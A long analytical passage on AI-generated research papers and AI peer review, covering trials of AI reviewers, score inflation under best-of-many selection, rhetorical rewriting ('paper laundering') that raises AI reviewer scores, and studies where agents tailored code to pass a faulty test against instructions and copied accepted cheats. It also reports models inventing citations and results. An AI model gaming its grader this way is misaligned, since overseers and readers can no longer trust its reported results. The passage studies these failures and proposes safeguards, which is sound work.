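One manuscript scored 6, 7 and 6, averaging 6.33, above the workshop's average acceptance threshold and in the top 45% of submissions. The other two did not meet the threshold. The organisers said the successful paper would in all likelihood have been accepted, but the team withdrew it because they had decided in advance to withdraw any AI-generated submission. In *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication*, Sakana AI calls it the first fully AI-generated paper to pass the same peer review as human scientists'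 work.

People chose which manuscripts to submit but didn't edit them. The successful paper began as one of 25 ideas, and the system made eight attempts at the experiments and 24 write-ups. Yamada's team picked one at each stage, checking that the code matched the idea and that the formatting was sound. They rightly point out that the same paper would have existed without this selection, among many others, but somebody would still have had to find it. The test shows what the system can produce when people do much of the selection.

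The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. If each of the three papers had a 70% chance of acceptance, there would be a 22% chance that at most one got in. The result therefore doesn't show whether the system's selected papers were better or worse than the average submission. The team judged that one paper met the workshop's standard and none met the main conference's. Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI for Auto-Research*, a survey of developments up to June 2026, that autonomous systems still don't consistently meet the standards of major venues.

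With its usual prompt, the Automated Reviewer rated all three papers below the standard for a conference. After the team adjusted the prompt to a workshop's standard, the reviewer rated only the successful paper above it. This is encouraging, but picking one of the three papers at random would have been right a third of the time.

The accepted paper also had a fault that its scores did not reflect. It reports that a method for training a network to handle combinations of familiar parts brought no benefit on arithmetic problems. When the team examined the code, they found that about 57% of the test problems were also in the training data, the same kind of leak as the image classifier bug that reproduction failed to expose. The workshop's referees were judging a manuscript, so it would be unfair to expect them to find a fault in the data-generating code. A paper can therefore pass peer review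 without anyone having checked its code.

### How reliable human reviewers are

The NeurIPS committees set a low standard for reviewer agents to match. The conference ran its two-committee experiment in 2014 and 2021, and Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) report in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* that each time, one committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. If both committees had chosen papers at random at the 2021 acceptance rate, that share would have been nearly three quarters. The decisions therefore partly reflected the papers themselves, but luck decided a large part of the programme.

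The overall agreement sounds better because most papers are rejected. *When Reviews Gate Access* (2026) reports that 23% of decisions changed under the second committee in 2021. Yamada's count, excluding withdrawn papers, is 27%.

Individual referees also agree only a little more often than chance. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) analyzed reviews of 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences and found that two referees preferred the same paper out of a pair 61.0% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

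Human referees miss planted errors too. In a 1998 study by Fiona Godlee and colleagues at the *British Medical Journal*, reviewers received a paper with eight deliberate weaknesses and commented on an average of two. Ten years later, Sara Schroter and colleagues gave a paper with nine major errors to the journal's reviewers, who found fewer than three on average, though many recommended rejection. These figures aren't directly comparable with those for AI reviewers, because the errors in the medical papers were mostly flaws in how a trial was designed or reported, which may be harder to spot than percentages that add up to more than 100.

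A referee who misses six of nine errors can still be useful if the next referee finds different ones. Kim's team split reviews into separate criticisms and found that only 3.1% of those from two human referees of the same paper overlapped, compared with 21.0% for two AI reviewers running on different companies' models. Disagreement between referees makes a journal's decision harder, but it helps an author who wants to know everything that might be wrong. Longino argued for criticism from several points of view, and a panel of AI reviewers provides less of that variety than its size suggests.

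### AI and human reviews side by side

The most favourable comparison for AI is in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026). It used 124 papers from a Harvard service that pays experts well to read academics' papers in full and write constructive comments before journal submission. The papers received 134 human reviews, and 88% of authors who answered a survey rated the feedback they received as high or very high in quality. King and Worthington know of no human reviews written under better conditions.

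Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each paper under two setups. In the first, it had the manuscript, the same guidelines as the human reviewers and no tools. In the second, it had specially written instructions and could search the web. GPT-5.5, from a different company, compared the AI reviews with the human ones, and former editors of major journals judged a sample. The AI reviews did much better than the human reviews on every measure. They cited no invented sources and made incorrect claims at about a third of the human rate.

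Using one language model to judge another is a weakness, since models can prefer text written by models. King and Worthington tested for this by rewriting the human reviews in the AI's style, and they checked the claims in each review against the manuscript. The former editors' verdicts are a further safeguard. The study did not measure whether papers improved more after AI reviews, although improving papers is the main purpose of such a service. The reviewers were also told not to focus on whether a paper suited a particular journal, so the results concern advice to authors and not the decision to publish.

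Kim's study used only human judges, 45 scientists who spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. They rated whether each criticism was correct, important and supported by enough evidence. On a measure combining all three, GPT-5.2 scored 60.0%, compared with 48.2% for the best-rated human referee of each paper. The scores for Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro did not differ significantly from the best human's.

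The AI reviewers benefited from a limit of five points per paper. They raised 4.2 on average, while human referees raised 8.8. A referee who lists nine concerns will probably include some minor ones, which lower the average quality even if the best five are excellent. When whole reviews were compared, GPT-5.2 matched or beat the best human on 48.6% of papers, according to the Carnegie Mellon University study. That is still a strong result, since the best human was chosen from up to three.

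Kim and colleagues found that AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the best human, whereas King and Worthington found far fewer incorrect claims in the AI reviews. The newer model may make fewer mistakes. The papers also differ. Those in Kim's study had an average of 5.5 supplementary files and nearly 300 code files, and the AI reviewers' most common faults included losing track of long material, not knowing a subfield's conventions and being too harsh about small matters.

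Two smaller studies of medical journals, which King and Worthington cite, reached different conclusions. For 119 articles in *BMJ Open*, human referees raised more detailed and more varied points than ChatGPT did. For 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal, two editors who didn't know who wrote each review preferred those by Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini on five of seven criteria. Both findings could be right, because AI reviews can be clear, thorough and courteous while making much the same points as each other. An editor who rates reviews one at a time would hardly notice the repetition.

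### A trial on 22,977 papers

*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest real-world trial, which took place at AAAI-26, a general conference on artificial intelligence. Every paper in full review received one clearly labelled AI review in addition to the human ones. The system produced all 22,977 reviews in less than a day, for under a dollar each. It examined each paper's argument, presentation, experiments, correctness and significance in separate stages, then wrote a review and criticised its own draft. The AI reviews contained no scores or recommendations and did not replace any human reviewers.

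The organisers collected 5,834 survey responses from authors and committee members, who rated AI and human reviews on a five-point scale. AI reviews scored higher on six of nine criteria, with the largest lead, 0.67 points, in identifying technical errors. Human reviews scored higher on avoiding technical errors of their own and on not dwelling on minor issues. In written comments, respondents complained most often about the AI reviews' weak judgement of a paper's novelty, significance and likely impact.

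The survey was voluntary, so people with strong opinions may be overrepresented. Authors were also more enthusiastic than committee members, perhaps because the AI's criticism came without a score, while a human review might have just led to their paper's rejection. The referees and chairs were more divided. Nearly half said the AI review had found something a person would have struggled to catch, and nearly half said it had missed something a person would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said the AI review had changed their evaluation of the paper.

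Biswas's team also planted 783 errors in papers from the previous year's conference. The system found 64% of them, compared with 43% for a single prompt given the same task. It found 76% of errors of correctness but only 45% of those concerning a paper's significance. The stage devoted to significance had found 53%, so the system left some of the errors it had found out of the final review. This is a weakness because deciding which problems to mention is part of a referee's job.

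### Agents4Science

AAAI-26 added AI reviews to an ordinary conference. Agents4Science, an online event in October 2025, went further by requiring AI agents to do most of the research and writing and having them review the submissions first. Human reviewers then assessed the top submissions, and 48 of 314 papers were accepted, according to Science News' *A conference just tested AI agents’ ability to do science*.

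Three AI reviewers scored the 253 complete submissions. A human expert then read each of the 79 with the highest scores, and the committee used both kinds of review to make its choice. This is the filter-then-committee arrangement from the base-rate example, and it meant that human experts didn't have to read more than two thirds of the submissions. But no one can tell how many good papers the filter removed, since the experts read only those that passed it. Having experts read a random sample of the other 174 would have given an estimate.

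Agents4Science used the NeurIPS guidelines and made all the reviews public, but authors couldn't reply or revise, even if an AI reviewer had misread their paper. In Longino's terms, it had a public venue and shared standards but little room for uptake of criticism, at least before the decision.

*Research Analysis*, an independent analysis of the published scores, reports that the three reviewers averaged 2.3, 3.0 and 4.2 on the same six-point scale. For 49% of papers, the highest and lowest scores were at least three points apart. A constant difference in generosity wouldn't affect a ranking by average score, because it would shift every paper's average by the same amount. But it would matter a great deal if one reviewer decided alone with a fixed threshold. At a threshold of 4, the most generous reviewer would probably accept many papers that the harshest would reject.

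### Why good comments don't make a good gate

Two papers on the training trick for an image classifier might report the same gain, but in one of them the gain comes from leaked test images. A reviewer might tell both authors to run more random seeds, add another dataset and explain a confusing figure. This advice could be correct, important and well supported, so it would score highly in a study like Kim's, but it wouldn't help decide which paper to accept.

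The most favourable studies mostly test advice to authors. King and Worthington's reviewers were helping authors revise, and the AAAI-26 reviews gave no verdict. Authors can ignore a mistaken comment and lose only a few minutes. A mistaken acceptance does more harm, particularly in a closed loop where other agents build on the paper. To decide well, a reviewer also has to judge how much each fault matters and how the paper compares with others, and AAAI-26 respondents found these abilities weakest.

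Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, found that reviewer agents running on GPT and Claude gave papers submitted to ICLR 2026 average scores of 7.3 and 6.1, while human referees averaged 4.3. Subtracting a few points from the AI scores would bring their averages closer to the human average, but it would not fix the weak correlation between AI and human scores, which was only 0.15.

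Baumann's team also examined 8,015 papers with at least one human and one AI-generated review. The AUC for predicting acceptance was 0.822 for average human scores and 0.710 for average AI scores. The comparison somewhat favours the human scores, because most reviews at the conference were human, so the human average usually drew on more reviews. The area chairs also saw the scores before deciding. Still, using the AI scores to accept or reject papers would be better than chance.

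Training AI judges on expert judgements may narrow the gap. Bao and colleagues asked scientists to rate research ideas that language models had derived from the scientists' own papers. Existing AI judges did little better than chance at predicting which of two ideas a scientist would prefer. A fairly small model trained on the ratings predicted the preferred biology idea 69% of the time for novelty, 62% for feasibility and 67% for the probability of being true. All three figures exceed the 61.0% agreement between human referees, although judging ideas is a different task from judging finished papers. But like Robin's judge, the model may have learned to overrate the same ideas experts do.

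For now, the evidence is stronger for giving authors AI comments than for letting an agent decide alone. ICML, another large machine-learning conference, offered authors AI feedback before its 2026 deadline. ICML reports that 73.3% of the 869 authors who answered its survey found the feedback very or mostly helpful, and that the suggestions allowed authors to make significant changes to their papers. Acceptance did not depend on the agent's verdict, so a bad comment did little damage, and authors had less reason to tailor their papers to the agent than if it had scored them.

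A simple experiment could test whether serious errors in a paper change an agent's verdict. Zubeldia's team has released its planted errors and the list of papers. Researchers could give the Automated Reviewer a clean copy of each paper and a copy with a serious error, then compare the acceptance rates. If the rates were equal, its agreement with past conference decisions would be a poor reason to trust it with new papers.

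## What happens when a system optimises for its own reviewer

The Automated Reviewer accepts about half of the papers that a conference rejected, even though their authors had never seen its scores. An AI scientist system can run its own reviewer any number of times before anyone sees the paper. If the reviewer has a weakness, the system may find it without any intent to deceive, just by keeping whatever scores well.

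It can do this through three loops:

- It writes many drafts and keeps the one with the highest score.
- It revises a single draft in response to reviews until the score rises.
- It trains the writing model with the reviewer's scores as a reward, which changes everything the model writes afterwards.

Reward hacking means raising a score by exploiting flaws in how the work is graded. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, similarly divides it into hacking through changes to a model's weights, selection among its outputs, and revisions to the text in its prompts. Co-Scientist's tournament combines selection with revision, because it selects hypotheses and feeds criticism back into prompts.

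### Why the top score overstates quality

Goodhart's law is usually quoted as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Hatzel, Steindl and Strich (2026), in *Review Arcade*, apply it to AI reviews, which may stop reflecting paper quality once authors optimise for them, even if they reflected it well before.

The simplest loop, picking the best of many drafts, is enough to show why. Suppose the true quality of a system's drafts averages 5 on a ten-point scale, with a standard deviation of one point. The reviewer's score is the true quality plus an error, which also has a standard deviation of one point. If both follow a bell curve, the expected quality of a draft with a given score is

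$$E[\text{quality} \mid \text{score}] = 5 + \frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_e^2}\,(\text{score} - 5)$$

where $\sigma_q$ and $\sigma_e$ are the standard deviations of quality and error. They are equal here, so only half of a draft's lead over the average is real. The middle columns of the table show what happens as the number of drafts grows.

| Drafts | Top score | True quality of the winner | True quality if one draft in 50 fools the reviewer |
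|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 7.2 | 6.1 | 5.9 |
| 100 | 8.5 | 6.8 | 5.2 |
| 1,000 | 9.6 | 7.3 | 5.0 |

With ordinary errors, selecting from a larger pool still produces a winner that is actually better, but the reviewer also overrates that winner by more as the pool grows, reaching nearly two points for the best of 100.

The last column includes a rarer kind of mistake as well. One draft in 50 is average but gets the top score because it contains something the reviewer badly misjudges, such as an invented result. A system that writes ten drafts has an 18% chance of picking such a draft, and one that writes 100 has an 87% chance. Quality therefore rises at first and then falls back to its starting level, while the score keeps rising. A designer who sees only scores can't tell which of the two cases applies.

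### CycleResearcher and its reviewer

Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *CycleResearcher*, built the training loop and also tried picking the best of many drafts. In their system, one language model, CycleResearcher, writes papers and another, CycleReviewer, reviews them. They trained CycleReviewer on the reviews of 4,189 papers submitted to ICLR 2024, and its accept-or-reject decisions matched the conference's 74% of the time, about as often as a single human expert's.

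In each round of training, CycleResearcher receives lists of references from recent machine-learning papers and writes three papers for each list. CycleReviewer scores all three. The highest-scoring paper becomes the winner, $y_w$, and the lowest-scoring the loser, $y_l$. Training then adjusts the writer to reduce

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log \pi(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

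Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the writer produces paper $y$ from the references $x$, and $|y|$ is the paper's length. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, $\beta$ sets the scale, and $\gamma$ sets the margin by which the winner should lead. The writer learns to make papers like the winner more probable, per word, than papers like the loser. The next round starts with new papers from the adjusted writer.

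To save time, Weng's team had CycleResearcher invent its experimental results, so the loop can reward a more convincing account of an experiment but not a better experiment. The team disclosed this and built a detector for the system's papers to discourage misuse.

The training raised the average CycleReviewer score only from 5.12 to 5.36, while picking the best of 100 drafts raised it to 7.02. Conference papers by human researchers averaged 5.69, so CycleReviewer rated the selected drafts far above published work.

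Three human experts gave the papers that the system had selected from 100 drafts an average of 4.8, which was 2.2 points lower than CycleReviewer's score. ICLR's own reviewers gave the average submission that year 5.5. The gap between the experts and CycleReviewer was only 0.7 points for papers by an early version of The AI Scientist, which CycleReviewer had not selected. The experts gave those papers 3.6, and CycleReviewer gave a sample of that system's papers 4.3. People may be harsher than CycleReviewer on machine-written papers in general, but that would probably explain only part of the larger gap for the selected drafts.

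The experts did not score unselected drafts by CycleResearcher. If they had marked those down by the same 0.7 points, the average would have been about 4.7, and selecting from 100 drafts would have barely raised the experts' scores. This estimate is rough and based on a few dozen papers, but it is what one would expect if most of the rise in the automated reviewer's scores came from its errors.

### Revision that includes new experiments

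A revision loop has a better chance of improving the science if the agent can run experiments between drafts. Vats, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *AppliedScientist*, gave an agent the papers and code from 30 ICLR submissions by human researchers. ICLR had rejected 25 of the papers and narrowly accepted five. The agent could search the literature, change the code, run new experiments and rewrite the paper, but it had to keep each paper's central idea. It revised each paper five times, at a cost of about $65 per paper.

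The team compared three sources of guidance. In the first, the agent started with the conference's human reviews, then received an AI review of each new version. In the second, the AI reviewer wrote all the reviews. In the third, self-revision, the agent saw no reviews and got the same instruction every round to find and fix its paper's weaknesses. The AI reviewer never saw earlier versions or scores, so it couldn't reward an agent merely for following its advice.

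Fresh reviews led to larger gains than self-revision, as scored by the AI reviewer that wrote them. In the condition that began with human reviews, the average score rose by 1.16 points, from 5.37 for the original papers to 6.53 for the best revision of each. Vats and colleagues also had both versions scored by Stanford Reviewer, an outside AI system whose reviews the agent never saw. It scored the revisions higher too, but by a smaller margin of 0.65 points. They conclude that the papers really improved.

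The papers probably did improve, but both gains overstate by how much, because taking the best of five revisions is another selection on a noisy score. If repeated scores of an unchanged paper had a standard deviation of one point, the best of five would beat the original by 1.16 points on average even if no revision had improved the paper. The team give the score of every version for ten randomly chosen papers. For these papers, the best revision beat the original by 1.3 points on average, while the last revision beat it by only 0.5.

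Both judges were language models, and no person scored the revised papers. Stanford Reviewer did not score the self-revised papers, so only the AI reviewer's own scores support the claim that its feedback beats self-revision.

The more convincing evidence is which faults the agent fixed. It resolved 128 of 150 weaknesses in execution, such as missing baselines or unclear writing, but only 2 of 18 in the idea itself, such as a lack of novelty. After five rounds of revision, the reviewer still objected to the lack of novelty. The team looked up the 23 earlier papers cited in the reviewer's remaining objections and found that all of them existed and supported the objections. An agent that had only learned to please its reviewer would probably have persuaded the reviewer to drop some of these objections.

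### Changing the words and keeping the science

An agent that can't run experiments can only change the text. In *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), two language models rewrote 120 submissions to ICLR 2026. The models were told to preserve the methods, reported numbers and findings, and software checked that citations, equations and code stayed the same. The models varied six features of the writing, one at a time, and made a stronger and a weaker version for each. Five AI reviewers then scored the originals and the rewrites on the conference's ten-point scale.

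| Feature | Change in score, stronger version | Change in score, weaker version |
|---|---|---|
| Emphasis on favourable comparisons in the results | +0.29 | −0.30 |
| Confidence of claims, including novelty | +0.19 | −0.35 |
| Breadth of claims | +0.14 | −0.29 |
| Signposting of contributions | +0.19 | +0.05 |
| Formality of technical language | +0.14 | +0.03 |
| Complexity of vocabulary and sentences | +0.02 | +0.01 |

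The effects are modest on average, though one combination of rewriter and reviewer raised scores by 0.93 points. Even modest effects can decide borderline cases. A paper was 13 percentage points more likely to score at least 6, roughly a weak acceptance, when it emphasised its results than when it played them down. Elaborate vocabulary had almost no effect on scores, so the AI reviewers weren't simply impressed by academic-sounding prose.

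They did penalise caution. Modest claims about novelty or scope lowered a paper's score by more than bold claims raised it. In a single review this is slightly unfair to careful authors, but a loop that keeps whatever scores well would steadily remove caution from a system's papers.

Papers that began with low scores tended to score higher after any rewriting, and those that began with high scores tended to score lower. Li and colleagues point out that this may partly be regression to the mean. A very low score is often partly due to bad luck, so the next score will probably be higher even if the paper is no better. A system that revises only its worst-scoring drafts will therefore overestimate how much revision helps. Comparing the stronger and weaker versions of the same paper avoids this problem.

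Li's team also tested a revision loop. With Claude Opus 4.8 as the rewriter, strengthening all six features at once raised scores by 0.29 points under the standard review instructions. A second pass brought the gain to 0.41, and a third added little. With GPT-5.5, the gain from the first pass was close to zero. Showing the rewriter a review before its second pass worked no better than having it rewrite again without one. Reviews did seem to help in AppliedScientist, perhaps because that agent could respond to a criticism with a new experiment.

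Stricter reviewing did not solve the problem. Li's team told the reviewers to demand concrete evidence for high ratings and not to reward presentation alone. Scores fell by 1.36 points on average, but the effect of the rewriting stayed about the same.

### Two conditions for automated review

Baumann and colleagues propose two necessary conditions for automating peer review. The system must preserve the variety of opinion among experts, and it must resist manipulation that raises scores without improving the science. They argue that current AI reviewers fail both conditions, and that meeting them would still not justify full automation, partly because someone has to be accountable for the decisions.

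To test the second condition, Baumann's team took 60 submissions to ICLR 2026 and gave a language model each paper with an AI review of it. The model rewrote the paper in one pass, without new experiments or human supervision, for about 25 cents. Across 24 combinations of instructions, rewriters and reviewers, scores rose by 0.45 points on average. The team calls this kind of rewriting "paper laundering". It breaks no current conference policy, although most conferences forbid hiding instructions to AI reviewers inside a paper.

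It is less certain how much of the rise is undeserved. The team found that most of the changes were stylistic, and that the more substantive ones were mostly interpretations the results didn't support. But clearer writing can deserve a slightly higher score, and Hatzel and colleagues object that the instructions allowed more than cosmetic changes and may have encouraged them. They ran their own loop of ten revisions on 984 language-processing papers, with one model as both editor and reviewer. Scores rose for 36% of the papers, and the method was effective only in some settings. Rewriting a paper for an AI reviewer evidently takes little effort and often raises its score, but it doesn't guarantee acceptance.

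For the first condition, Baumann's team measured how similar reviews are in meaning and wording, on a scale where identical texts score 1. Human reviews of the same paper averaged 0.81 and AI reviews 0.88. The gap was larger for reviews of different papers, at 0.47 for people and 0.65 for GPT-5.1. Claude began a question with the same stock phrase in its reviews of 22% of the papers, whereas the most common human phrases appeared in fewer than 1%. Among the reviews that the conference actually received, the gap was much smaller, with AI-generated reviews at 0.49 and the others at 0.47, perhaps because the AI-generated ones came from many different models and prompts.

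The two failures make each other worse. Human referees also have biases, but these vary from person to person, so a paper tailored to one referee may irritate the next. In these experiments, the scores of different AI reviewers correlated at 0.49, and laundering raised scores from all of them. Laundering also made the papers more alike. If every author optimised for the same reviewers, papers would drift towards one style, and a good but unusual paper might be at a disadvantage.

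### Cheating that spreads between agents

The systems discussed so far each had one writer. When many agents share a record of their work, one agent's way of beating the reviewer can spread to the others. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents.

The agents received programming problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. Their instructions were not to tailor code to the tests, and to stop and report any problem they could not solve as specified. An agent counted as cheating if it tailored its code to pass the faulty test. In most of the experiments the agents ran on one OpenAI model, and 7% of them cheated when working alone.

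Agents working in teams could see their teammates' submissions and whether the automatic check had accepted them. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. A single accepted cheat was enough to prompt cheating, and the agents wrote their own code instead of copying their teammate's. Models differed a great deal, though, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

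Rejecting a cheat did little to stop later agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer that read the code approved only 1 of 172 cheats. But 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record cheated too, even though it was nearly always marked as rejected. In another experiment, a note that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance and penalised the cheater reduced cheating only from 96% to 68%.

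Vaid suggests two explanations. The first is that agents take an accepted cheat as permission, and they often cited the acceptance in their reasoning. The second is that agents can learn how to cheat from the record, where an honest agent whose correct code has just failed can find code that passes. Marking that code as rejected removes the permission, but agents can still see the method.

Warnings also worked better before the check had accepted a cheat. When an honest agent warned the team about an unlabelled cheat, 20% of agents went on to cheat, but 82% did so when the same warning came after the check had accepted the cheat. Cheating also carried over to new problems within one conversation. Of the agents that had seen a cheat accepted, 70% cheated on the new problems, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's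 notes, the figure was 39%, so replacing the agents removed most of the effect.

These tasks were impossible to complete honestly, which must have made cheating more likely. Research can put an agent in the same position, for example when it has to show that a method beats a baseline and the method doesn't. Later agents would then learn from a shared archive of papers and reviews which presentations of a failed experiment had passed review. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests, and leaves open whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would stop cheating from spreading.

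### Ways to protect the score

One precaution is to hold back a reviewer that the writer never sees. AppliedScientist shows why this is useful, since the outside reviewer found a gain only about half as large. The precaution works best if the two reviewers make different mistakes. In the example of the 100 drafts, the system's own reviewer overrated the winner by nearly two points. If an outside reviewer's errors had a correlation of 0.5 with those of the system's own reviewer, it would still overrate the winner by almost one point. Developers also have to avoid using the outside reviewer's scores to choose between versions of the system, because those scores would then become a target too.

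Using a different model family for the held-back reviewer should lower that correlation and can expose biases specific to the first family, but not biases the two share. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026), which compares 12 models, reports that the Gemini, Qwen and Llama families overrate papers, by up to 2.43 points, while GPT-5.4 underrates them. In Baumann's experiments, GPT reviewers tended to raise their scores for GPT-rewritten papers more than Claude did, but Claude's scores rose too. Li's five reviewers, from four companies, generally shared a preference for bold claims and for results that were emphasised.

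Rotating reviewers during a run would make it harder for the writer to adapt to any one of them. The evidence for this is indirect, because none of these studies rotated reviewers inside a loop. Li's team found that rewriting changed the reviewers' scores by different amounts, and Claude Sonnet 5 gave lower scores after most kinds of rewriting. A writer that faced all five reviewers in turn would therefore gain less from adapting to one. Over a long run, however, it could still learn what they have in common. The designer would also have to correct for how leniently each reviewer scores, or the scores would jump whenever a lenient one was used.

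Tying scores to executed checks goes further, because persuasive writing can't change what a program outputs when it runs. Ding and colleagues point to FunSearch, which runs each program a language model proposes, keeps only those that score well, and has produced advances in mathematics. Such checks are rarer in systems that write papers. Of the nine systems in their survey that ran a closed loop, seven only re-ran things mechanically and one claimed a validation that nobody outside had checked. The ninth, which was externally validated, predates language-model agents.

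Even narrow checks can help. *Paper Pilot* (Jha, Chaudhary and Kulkarni, 2026) found that two commercial models under pressure to cite sources invented up to 25% of their citations. When rules tied every citation to approved evidence, the models invented none and marked the gaps instead. But a real source may still not support the sentence that cites it. Vaid's faulty test was also an executed check, and agents beat it because it was wrong and they could see it. A check protects a score only as far as it measures the right thing and the writer can't tailor the work to pass it.

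### Authors who write for referees

Human authors optimise for reviewers too. They cite likely referees, put their strongest result first and add experiments they expect reviewers to request. They can also take advantage of randomness in reviewers' decisions by sending a rejected paper to one venue after another. If each venue wrongly accepted 17% of bad papers, as the second NeurIPS committee did, and the venues' errors were independent, a bad paper sent to five venues would have a 61% chance of getting into at least one.

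Human authors take years to learn what reviewers like, but a system with its own reviewer can go through a hundred drafts in an afternoon. Authors also rarely know who their referees will be, so they have to write for a range of tastes.

The larger difference comes after acceptance. A published paper has readers the author didn't choose, who want something from it other than a score. A rival wants to find the flaw, a doctoral student needs the method to work on new data, and an engineer will drop the method if it doesn't work. An author who expects such readers has a reason to leave out a claim that the referees would have accepted. This pressure is slow and uneven, and many papers never get a reader who tests them.

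In a closed loop, the next reader of an accepted result is often another agent running on the same model, which may assume the result is correct. A more demanding reader would have to be an agent that needs the result to work and tries it with its own code before anyone counts it as a success.

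## Agents that re-run the work

Most reviewer agents read the finished paper, as most human referees do. An agent can also run the code behind the paper, or read that code. Each of these checks catches different faults:

| Fault | Reading the paper | Running the code again | Reading the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test answers leaked into the training data | Rarely | No, the false result comes back | Often |
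| A reported number that doesn't return | Rarely | Yes | Rarely |
| A method that differs from its description | Rarely | No | Yes, with the paper alongside |
| A conclusion that the results don't support | Often | No | Sometimes |

The AI Scientist's workshop paper had the first fault, and its developers found the leak only when they examined the code.

Torres (2026), in *No. 036* of The Hallway Track, reports an example of the third fault from Carlisle Rainey of Florida State University. A researcher assumes a normal distribution with a variance of 2 and writes N(0, 2). The statistical language Stan treats the second number as a standard deviation, so the program uses a variance of 4. It runs without an error message and gives the same wrong answer every time. Rainey argues that human reviewers routinely miss such errors and that researchers should at least use coding agents to look for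 them.

### Four checks on a finished paper

*ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) tests Google's system of the same name on 107 machine-learning problems from recent conference papers. For each problem, the system re-creates the published result on part of the data, looks for weaknesses in the method, tries its own ideas and writes a paper about the best one. It improved on the published method in 86 cases. Each problem took two to three days and cost about $3,800. The average improvement was 25.2% but the median was only 7.7%, so a few very large gains account for much of the average.

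The team then put some of the papers through an integrity audit that Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026) had developed for an earlier Google system, ScientistOne. It has four steps:

1. Re-run the code. A language model extracts the reported score from the paper, and software runs the submitted code again. The paper passes if the two scores match, within a tolerance for random variation.
2. Look for broken rules. Language models read the code alongside the task's rules and vote on whether it cheats. Google Research's *Science One Framework* gives the example of code that reads the file with the correct answers.
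3. Verify the citations. Software looks up every reference in several scholarly databases, and a language model examines near-misses, such as a real identifier attached to an invented description.
4. Match the method to the code. Language models compare the paper's method section with the program and vote. Leaving out details is acceptable, but describing a fundamentally different algorithm isn't.

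Only the first step runs the research code. The second and fourth depend on how well a language model analyzes a program. The third checks whether a cited work exists, but not whether it supports the sentence citing it.

Systems without such safeguards do badly on these checks. Meng's team audited 75 papers by five systems, and in the worst cases only 42% of a system's papers had scores that returned, 21% of its references were invented, and 20% of its method sections matched the code. ScientistTwo did much better, particularly after three additional agents had repaired its papers:

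| Check | Without repairs | With repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Papers whose scores returned | 50 of 50 | 49 of 49 |
| Papers whose code broke the rules | 1 of 50 | 0 of 49 |
| Invented references | 19 of 1,840 | 0 of 1,814 |
| Papers whose method matched the code | 39 of 50 | 49 of 49 |

The repairs mattered most for the last check. A coding agent listed the differences between the paper and the code, and a writing agent corrected the method section. Correcting the paper was the right repair because a paper should describe what its authors ran. The system discarded the one solution that broke the rules.

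The developers ran the audit themselves with AI agents and name no outside auditor. Four of the seven also worked on ScientistOne. The repair agents looked for the same faults as the audit, so the perfect scores show mainly that the repairs satisfied this kind of check. The audit covered 49 of the 86 papers. Even if it never misses a violation, finding none in 49 papers is compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 6%. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) notes that most of the evidence about ScientistTwo comes from its developers, and reports finding no public release that outsiders could test.

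AI auditors also raise false alarms. In Agents4Science's *Code Audit Report* on one submission to that conference, the auditor wrongly flagged GPT-5, o3 and o4-mini, which the code used, as nonexistent models. It was relying on information as of January 2025, before OpenAI released them.

Nam's team used two AI reviewers to judge whether the papers were worth publishing, which none of the four checks measures. ScholarPeer, whose reviews ScientistTwo uses to revise its drafts, gave the 86 papers an average of 7.5 out of 10 and accepted 92% of them. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which the team kept out of development, gave them an average of 5.7 and accepted 72%.

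Even if the second reviewer is stricter, that wouldn't explain why the two reviewers' scores changed so differently during revision. On 49 of the problems, two rounds of review and new experiments raised ScholarPeer's average score from 5.2 to 7.6, but the Stanford reviewer's only from 5.6 to 5.7. The Stanford reviewer's acceptance rate did rise from 49% to 69%, so some papers probably improved enough to cross its threshold. Nine human reviewers compared 33 of ScientistTwo's papers with accepted papers by people and judged them about equal overall. The papers therefore seem reasonably good, though ScholarPeer seems to overrate them.

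### What an exact match can hide

One of ScientistTwo's methods recognises images of a kind that a classifier never saw in training. At a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, ScientistTwo's method wrongly accepts 2.17% of unfamiliar ones, compared with 3.76% for the published method. The auditing agent reran the program and reproduced every number exactly. It also recomputed some saved intermediate data to rule out fabrication.

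The match was exact because the re-run used the same trained network and the same random seed. If that network happened to suit the new method, the re-run would have repeated the same lucky result. Training several networks from new seeds would have been a better test.

The agents had also redesigned the method after seeing an earlier version's results on CIFAR-10, the test collection where the final version gained most. The auditor was right that the final program learns nothing from the test images, but the agents had chosen its design partly based on results on those images. Human researchers routinely do this too, and measuring how much it inflates a method's results requires new test images.

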